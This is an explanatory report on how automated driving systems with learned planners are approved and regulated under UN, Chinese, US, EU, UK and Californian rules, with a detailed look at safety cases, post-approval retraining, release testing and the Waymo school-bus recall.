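A developer with a finished safety case still needs permission to put the vehicle on the road, and who gives that permission depends on the country. In the EU, an approval authority assesses a vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule yet requires them to show anyone a safety case. The technical text of the UN rules of June 2026 is the same for both kinds of country, but their obligations to use it are very different.

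### One text under two treaties

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, voted twice on the same requirements for automated driving systems. The first vote approved UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 treaty whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The second established Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the US, China and Canada.

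A UN Regulation is binding in the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals (Inside Global Tech, 2026). A manufacturer with a Japanese approval could therefore sell the same vehicle in Germany. A GTR is a template and can't authorise sales. Under the 1998 treaty, each member country should start the process of adopting some or all of the text, and explain to WP.29 in writing if it can't (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). Countries may also set stricter rules. The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the US won't copy the text into its regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Transport Canada raises the possibility of adapting it to Canadian law (*United Nations global technical regulation automated driving systems*).

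The GTR has been in the treaty's official register since the day of the vote, but Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the 62 parties six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. That many objections are unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The January date is later than the one UN News gave in June, when it reported that the rules would take effect in about a month.

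### What the manufacturer has to show

Japan's delegate told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). The last column of this table adds the difficulty each requirement is likely to raise for a learned planner.

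| Requirement | What the manufacturer provides | Difficulty for a learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited processes for controlling risk, from development to the end of service | They have to cover data collection and labelling, where many defects start |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its ODD | No line of code explains why the car slows for a parked van |
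| Credible test environments | The scope and limits of each set of simulation tools | Small flaws in simulated images can change the planned path |
| Tests | Results from simulation, a track and real roads | Passing one scene is weak evidence about similar ones |
| Data recording | Safety-related data in a standard format, with help to interpret it | A log can show what the car did without showing why |
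| In-service monitoring | Investigations of safety-related events and reports to the authorities | The cause of an error may be hard to isolate |

The requirements for the driving itself contain no numbers. Under the January 2026 draft, as quoted by Sidley, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. It must also obey traffic rules and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, a standard that manufacturers may apply in more than one way.

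No number of test runs can prove that a learned planner will never cause a collision, so the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable, and the authority has to decide whether it agrees. Compliance with traffic rules is also hard to show, because a planner that imitates human drivers may have learned their speeding and rolling stops. The planner contains no written rules for an assessor to inspect, so the evidence has to come from how it drives or from a separate monitor that enforces the rules.

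Parts of the assessment are still unclear. The draft required an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of driverless cars in the US, objected that the draft didn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. Authorities may run their own confirmatory tests but don't have to. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment and that some assessments had no matching requirement. A guidance document (version dated 13 November) is supposed to help authorities apply the regulation consistently.

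Many carmakers may buy an end-to-end stack from a supplier instead of training their own. To avoid repeating the same assessment for every car model, the UK has raised the idea of approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. GlobalAutoRegs lists the UK's doubts about this, including unclear legal responsibility and suppliers who withhold information. End-to-end stacks also have a technical problem, because the planner learned from cameras in particular positions on a particular car, and moving them to the roof of a van could change the planned path. Each vehicle would still need much of the testing even if the stack had its own approval.

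### The older UN rules for Levels 2 and 3

Two older UN regulations cover systems that people easily confuse with those under Regulation 185.

| UN Regulation | What it covers | Role of the person in the driver's seat | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | Driver control assistance, Level 2 | Watches the road throughout | 2024 |
| 157 | Automated lane keeping, Level 3 | Takes over on request | 2020 |
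| 185 | Automated driving at Level 3 and above | Depends on the system; there may be nobody | 2026, expected in force January 2027 |

Under the UN text of Regulation 171, the driver remains responsible, so an approval is not evidence that the car can drive alone. Regulation 157 covers automated driving, although Inside Global Tech groups it with driver assistance. It applies only to keeping the car in its lane, so a developer can't use it to get approval for a robotaxi that turns at junctions. In September 2026, the working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to Regulation 157 on safety management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

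### China

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). It requires a system to be as safe as "a qualified and attentive human driver" performing the same driving task. A Level 3 car must also monitor whether the driver can take over, and carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre by itself if the driver doesn't respond.

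The Chinese benchmark resembles the UN's. China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China also introduced a standard on simulation testing in 2026.

Extra detail would be most useful in test scenarios. If every company's car faces the same scenarios, an authority can compare the results directly. It can't easily compare safety cases, because each company organises its own differently. However, a developer can train its planner on published scenarios, and the car may then do better in the test than on the road. A developer entering China should check which scenarios the standard prescribes for its ODD and what counts as passing, because "qualified and attentive" doesn't set a numerical threshold.

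### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and wipers. None of these standards covers the quality of automated driving. A company can therefore install a learned planner in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals without federal approval. If the car turns out to be unsafe, NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall.

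A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may not meet standards written for human drivers, so its maker needs an exemption. NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and find that the exemption is in the public interest. The application must also meet one of four legal tests, one of which is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet the standards. On 30 July 2026, Zoox received an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026).

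Under a procedure that NHTSA announced in June 2025, exemptions can come with operating conditions that the agency changes as the system develops. The agency might first allow low speeds in one district and later add faster roads. NHTSA therefore has more advance control over a robotaxi without a steering wheel than over an ordinary car with the same planner. It is also proposing changes to individual standards, such as those on wipers and brakes, to reduce the need for exemptions for vehicles without manual controls.

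NHTSA describes its 2021 crash-reporting order as an enforcement tool and is drafting a permanent rule to replace it. The order gives the agency information only after a crash, so it can't substitute for evidence before launch.

A federal standard for automated driving is at an early stage. NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements. In July it started a three-year, $5 million partnership with an arm of SAE International to develop performance standards. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that this work shouldn't replace binding rules.

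NHTSA is also rewriting its 2017 voluntary guidance. *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving* outlines a plan to release drafts one chapter at a time. Possible chapter topics include safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

Two bills in Congress would bring safety cases into federal law. The SELF DRIVE Act covers passenger vehicles and would override state bans on deploying them. The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill, includes a manufacturer-led safety case for driverless trucks. In the summer of 2026, the Eno Center for Transportation thought the current Congress was unlikely to pass a law on passenger vehicles. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

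### The EU, the UK and California

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Approval authorities, or the technical services that test for them, assess each system against the European Commission's specifications, using tests and the manufacturer's documents on safety and safety management. A 2026 amendment added specifications for automated valet parking. The 2022 text also gave an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but allowed manufacturers to justify other measures. At 25 miles per hour, that limit is one death per 250 million miles, about a third of the American rate for human driving. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon after the regulation is adopted.

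In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval of the vehicle with authorisation for self-driving, licences for operators and supervision in use. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical part of the approval. The government still has to write much of the detailed legislation, so a developer can't yet know everything it will have to submit. A vehicle that satisfies Regulation 185 would still need British authorisation, and its operator might need a licence.

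California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them commercially. A company that carries paying passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities regulator. In April 2026, the state created a way to get permits for driverless freight and updated its requirements for data reporting and for plans to work with emergency services, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. Permits also let the DMV intervene quickly, as it did with Waymo's freeway service in November.

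### The systems compared

| Where | Who decides | Main evidence | Fixed pass mark for automated driving | Demands specific to learned systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval authority in one country, with recognition by the others | Safety management audit, safety case, three kinds of test | None overall | None yet; under discussion |
| GTR 26 | Each country, under its own law | As above | None overall | None yet; under discussion |
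| China | National authorities | Compliance with the mandatory standard | Human benchmark without a number, plus detailed provisions | None identified |
| US, federal | Manufacturer; NHTSA for exemptions | Self-certification, then crash reports | None yet | None |
| EU | Approval authority | Tests, safety documents, safety management | Indicative death rate in the 2022 text | None identified |
| UK | National authorities | Technical approval, authorisation, operator licence | Detailed rules still to come | None identified |
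| California | DMV; utilities regulator for paid rides | Permit applications, emergency plans, data reports | None identified | None identified |

### Fixed tests or judged arguments

American law requires a federal safety standard to be practicable, to meet a need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms". Its test procedures must also be objective, so that manufacturers can ensure their vehicles comply. By contrast, an authority under Regulation 185 must judge whether an argument is good enough. The two approaches are hard to combine in one rule, a problem NHTSA will have to address in its work on performance requirements.

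An objective test for the parked van might require the car to stop without contact when a dummy steps out 12 metres ahead. The manufacturer can check whether the car passes before applying for approval, and any laboratory should get the same result. But different assessors may reach different conclusions about the same safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft GTR never defines how many scenarios are "sufficient", which leaves manufacturers with "an infinite test space". It adds that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal against one, and argues that no country has the expertise to assess safety cases in such depth.

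Mutual recognition makes uneven judgement more serious, because if one authority accepts a weak argument, the manufacturer can sell the car in every country that applies the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK told Switzerland, in answer to a question, that the draft's competence requirement applies only to the authority that grants an approval. A country that receives the car may therefore have nobody able to check the decision.

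The alliance also fears that lawyers could use a manufacturer's safety documents against it in American courts. This concern is reasonable because a good safety case lists its own weaknesses, and a company that expects the list to be used against it at trial may leave some out. However, the alliance represents the companies that would have to comply, and one of its proposals undermines its main complaint. It wants to replace the "competent and careful" benchmark with the absence of unreasonable risk, which has no numerical threshold either. The alliance supported the adoption of the GTR and regards safety cases as useful, but it objects to making approval of the case a condition of sale.

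A more basic weakness of fixed tests is that a learned planner can pass a scenario and fail a slightly different one. It may stop beside a white van but fail to stop beside a grey one. Fixed tests work well for brakes because a car's stopping distance barely changes from day to day and doesn't depend on what is parked beside the road. Suppose a standard contains 50 scenarios and the laboratory runs each three times. A planner that fails once in 1,000 independent runs has an 86% chance of passing all 150, and one that fails once in 100 has a 22% chance. The developer can improve those odds by training on the 50 scenarios, without making the car any safer elsewhere.

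A regulator could reduce that problem by publishing ranges instead of fixed scenarios and choosing the exact speeds, positions and lighting on the day of the test. The test would stay objective because the manufacturer would know the whole range in advance. The regulator could also require a failure rate, such as fewer than one failure in 1,000 approaches. But at five minutes a run, 3,000 runs on a track would take 250 hours for one hazard and 10,000 hours for 40 hazards. Most runs would therefore have to take place in simulation, and somebody would still have to judge the narrower question of whether the simulator is good enough.

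For an end-to-end planner, a safety case is the better main requirement, and fixed tests should set a minimum within it. If a car hits a dummy in a test, the authority can reject the planner without reviewing the rest of the safety case. But the tests can't establish that a planner is safe on untested streets. NHTSA acknowledged in 2025, in a passage that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes, that the data and methods for performance standards don't exist yet. Until they do, an American standard made only of objective tests would probably be either very narrow or easy to pass.

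A safety case that supports each line of argument with measurements also prepares a developer for both approaches. An authority applying Regulation 185 can judge the argument that each measurement supports, and an American manufacturer could reuse the measurement if NHTSA later adopts a similar test.

Rules written for learned systems may come later. In the review that Japan has proposed, the UN group would identify the problems that end-to-end systems raise, consider requirements for them and then amend the text. Japan is concerned about poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group has put end-to-end systems on the agenda for its meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, and that it plans at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. A developer who applies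 in 2027 will therefore probably face general rules, and will have to persuade the authority that its evidence suits a network whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

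## Updating the network after approval

A safety case describes one trained network, but developers keep collecting data and retraining after approval. Each new version has different weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does, so it may drive differently anywhere in the ODD, including on streets where nobody intended a change. The developer has to work out which parts of the safety case still hold for each release.

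### Why a fix at one junction can cause harm at another

Suppose the driverless shuttle waits too long at junction A, where a hedge hides the traffic. Engineers retrain the planner on more recordings of drivers edging forward there. Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error at A. For a small step of size η, the error at another junction, B, changes by about

ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

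where g_A and g_B are gradients, lists of numbers that give the effect of each weight on the error at A and at B. If both junctions call for similar driving, the product is usually positive and the shuttle improves at B too. If a careful driver would wait at B, the product may be negative, and the shuttle may start edging out there as well. A separate written rule for each junction would avoid this, but in a jointly trained network largely the same weights process the images of every junction.

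Engineers can reduce the side effects of retraining by mixing old scenes into the new training data or by freezing part of the network, as UniAD does to save memory. Neither method confines the change to junction A, because the updated weights also affect driving at junction B.

Modular software only partly limits the problem. If engineers replace just the detector, the planner's code stays the same but its input changes. A new detector that places pedestrians 30 centimetres closer to the lane could make the planner brake for people who are standing still.

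Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its robotaxis predict what other road users intend to do. The robotaxis already had features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a robotaxi waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The robotaxi then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

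Waymo could at least trace the fault to a change in prediction. With a single network, engineers might know only that the new version no longer waits where the old one did.

### A release procedure

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list the main tasks for a change after deployment, which include impact assessment, regression testing (checking that what worked before still works), renewed validation and an updated safety case. For impact assessment, they suggest methods such as dividing the system into functions. This works for ordinary software, where engineers can trace which functions use the changed code. After retraining, they can't rule out an effect on anything the planner does, so the tests have to cover all of it:

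1. Freeze the release. Store the training data, labels, code, weights and simulator version under one number, so that engineers can reproduce any result and return to the old version.
2. Rerun the whole scenario suite, including scenes unrelated to the fix. Keep some scenarios from the training team, because repeated tuning against the same suite can raise scores without improving driving elsewhere.
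3. Compare the old and new versions scene by scene, on the same scenarios and the same road logs.
4. Run the new version silently in cars that the old version is driving.
5. Release it to a few vehicles.
6. Widen the release or withdraw it, according to limits set before the first car received it.

The comparison in step 3 matters because the total number of failures can fall even when the update introduces new ones. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 80. The new version may have fixed 60 failures and introduced 40, and those 40 could all involve wheelchair users. The overall improvement is also uncertain. If the 100 changed results were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 6% of the time. Some results also change when the same version runs twice, so engineers should rerun the old version to measure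 that variation.

In silent operation, the new version receives live sensor data and plans a path, but the car doesn't follow it. This exposes the new version to real traffic without risk, but it is still an open-loop test. If the old version slows to 30 km/h for a parked van, the new version's next plan also starts from 30 km/h, even if it would have approached at 45 km/h. Engineers should therefore find the moments when the two plans differ and simulate the new version driving on from there.

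Limits for the first vehicles have to use common events, because crashes are too rare to reveal much this early. Suppose the old version brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, and 100 cars with the new version drive 100 miles each on the first day. If the rate hasn't changed, they will brake hard about 10 times in total. Withdrawing the version at 18 hard brakes would cause a false alarm about 1.4% of the time and catch a doubling of the rate 70% of the time. After three days, a limit of 43 would catch a doubling 99% of the time. Over the same 30,000 miles, a fleet that just met the shuttle's target would have an average of 0.015 injury crashes.

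If the old version has the same fault, returning to it doesn't help, but the developer can restrict where the cars drive. According to NHTSA, when Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then enter standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. All affected cars had these interim measures by 20 April 2026.

### How much of the old record still counts

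Showing at 95% confidence that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers takes about 275 million miles without a death, by RAND's calculation. Suppose the old version has driven 200 million such miles. If each of them counts with weight w, the new version still has to drive

N = 275 − 200w

million miles without a death. The last column below shows the risk of choosing too high a weight. It gives the chance that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass if the old record turned out to be irrelevant.

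| Weight of old miles | Miles still to drive | Chance of passing if the old record is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 million | 44% |
| ½ | 175 million | 15% |
| 0 | 275 million | 5% |

Statisticians call this kind of discount a power prior. If r is the death rate per million miles, the chance of 200 million miles without a death is e^(−200r). Raising it to the power ½ gives e^(−100r), the chance for 100 million miles. The mathematics is sound, but choosing the weight requires separate evidence.

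Miles driven before the update can be weighted most heavily as evidence about parts that haven't changed. They can count in full toward a claim about the backup brakes, unless the new planner uses the brakes differently. They may also count toward claims about the road, such as how often people step out from behind vans.

Even if the two versions of the planner almost always plan the same path, the developer has to examine the cases where they differ. If the plans differ on only one mile in 1,000, but those miles are now 1,000 times as deadly as the old average, the death rate roughly doubles.

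A history of earlier updates is better evidence. If a developer has released ten versions, it can check how well each version's near-miss rate predicted the next version's. Close agreement would justify giving the earlier versions' record some weight when estimating the new version's near-miss rate, but less when estimating its death rate, because deaths are too rare to check in the same way. A single bad release should lower that weight considerably.

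For the planner's rare and deadly errors, a weight of zero is therefore the sensible starting point, and the developer should have to justify anything higher. New sensors, a new network design or a wider ODD make a higher weight harder to justify. But with a weight of zero, even 175 million miles would take more than ten months to drive at Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, which was about 50 million miles in three months. Many developers will have retrained the network again by then, so most of the case for a new release has to come from scenario tests and from events more common than deaths.

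### Signs that an assumption is failing

Safety performance indicators track these more common events. The European Commission's October 2026 paper on warning signs of crashes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses and risky behaviour. Leading indicators are more useful just after an update because data on them accumulates faster. Each indicator should correspond to an assumption in the safety case.

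| Indicator | Assumption it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking per 1,000 miles | The planner slows early for hazards | A planner that misses hazards also brakes less |
| Monitor vetoes per 1,000 miles | Dangerous plans are rare | A worse monitor vetoes less |
| Requests to remote staff per hour | Staff can answer in time | Cars may stop asking when they should |
| New kinds of event per 1,000 encounters | The scenario list covers the ODD | The count depends on how finely engineers divide events |

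An indicator needs both an upper and a lower limit. The shuttle's safety case allows 100 dangerous planner errors per million miles and assumes that the monitor catches 95% of them. If both figures are exactly right, engineers reviewing the vetoes should find about 95 justified ones per million miles. A count of 300 would mean that the planner makes at least three times as many dangerous errors as the case allows. A count of 20 could mean that the planner has improved, or that the monitor now misses most of the errors. Engineers can tell which by inserting known dangerous plans and counting how many the monitor rejects.

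The developer should also decide in advance what happens when an indicator crosses its limit. Otherwise, a team under pressure to keep the service running may find a reason to raise the limit.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo took about two months after the August 2025 release to detect and correct the school-bus fault. Most of these dates come from Waymo's report to NHTSA, and the date of the investigation comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

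| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | Field monitoring records a car that slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the bus retracts its stop arm |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by media reports |
| During October | Waymo engineers examine a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
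| 5–17 November | After validation, Waymo installs the fix in stages across the affected fleet |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix when Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions.

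Field monitoring recorded the first known event within about a week of the wide release, but Waymo only later identified it as part of a pattern. Limiting the release until the cars had enough relevant encounters could have helped. If a new version wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 20, a developer needs 59 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The first stage of a release should therefore last until the cars have met enough stopped school buses, however many miles that takes.

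The fix was harder to verify than to install. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports Waymo's view that the updates had meaningfully improved performance. But the Austin school district counted five more violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November violations may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, but the December violation came after Waymo had updated the whole fleet.

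On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason, a wrong answer from remote staff. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation agency, states that the car stopped and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix prioritized waiting for the bus over keeping out of other vehicles' way, but it couldn't prevent a human error like this. A test of the software alone would have missed this failure, so verification has to include remote staff.

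In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it may have been much longer. For example, if there were ten incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the ten months after, the monthly rate would have fallen by 70%. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't compare the rates.

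Bot Mutiny also quotes Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but a citation depends on somebody recording the car, and schools are closed for much of the summer. A count of all encounters with stopped school buses since the last update would be better evidence. About 300 encounters in a row without a violation would show, at 95% confidence, that the cars commit violations in fewer than one in 100 encounters.

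### How regulators treat a new version

Under the UN system, a manufacturer that changes an approved vehicle may need an extension of the approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers supervised systems, has chapters on software identification and on extending approvals. UN Regulation 156 adds requirements for managing software updates, including a process for assessing whether an update affects an approved system. Retraining a planner will nearly always affect the approved system, so an authority could face a new application every few weeks.

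In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a way to avoid this, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would assess a manufacturer's "AI management system", which would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in service. They would not have to approve each model update again, since no authority could repeat a full assessment for every retraining. But a manufacturer with a good process can still release faulty software. Waymo had field monitoring, a safety board and staged deployment, and the school-bus fault still spread through its fleet. An authority could instead agree on the tests and limits for updates in advance, and require a new assessment if a version failed them or the manufacturer wanted to change the sensors, network design or ODD.

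The new UN rules also require monitoring and reporting throughout a vehicle's life, which should help authorities notice a bad update. Some details are still open. The UK has asked what manufacturers should record and report after a car brings itself to a safe stop, and whether the automated feature should then stay off. Because Regulation 185 isn't in force yet, no authority has had to handle a retrained network under it.

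In the US, NHTSA's adjustable authorisations apply only to vehicles with an exemption from federal standards. The exemption permanently requires the vehicles to remain under the agency's oversight. At the same time, NHTSA issues a separate operational authorisation that sets the current limits on their use. The agency can later replace this authorisation with a wider one, for instance at the manufacturer's request, and says that terms may also need to change when safety issues arise. Its first review can therefore focus on what the vehicles can do now, without anticipating every later stage.

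This suits a staged expansion of the ODD better than repeated retraining of the network. The agency's notice ties each authorisation to the system's capabilities and doesn't describe a separate check for each software version. A new network could therefore start driving under an authorisation based on the old network's performance, unless the terms require the manufacturer to report the change first. Driverless cars that need no exemption have no authorisation for NHTSA to adjust.
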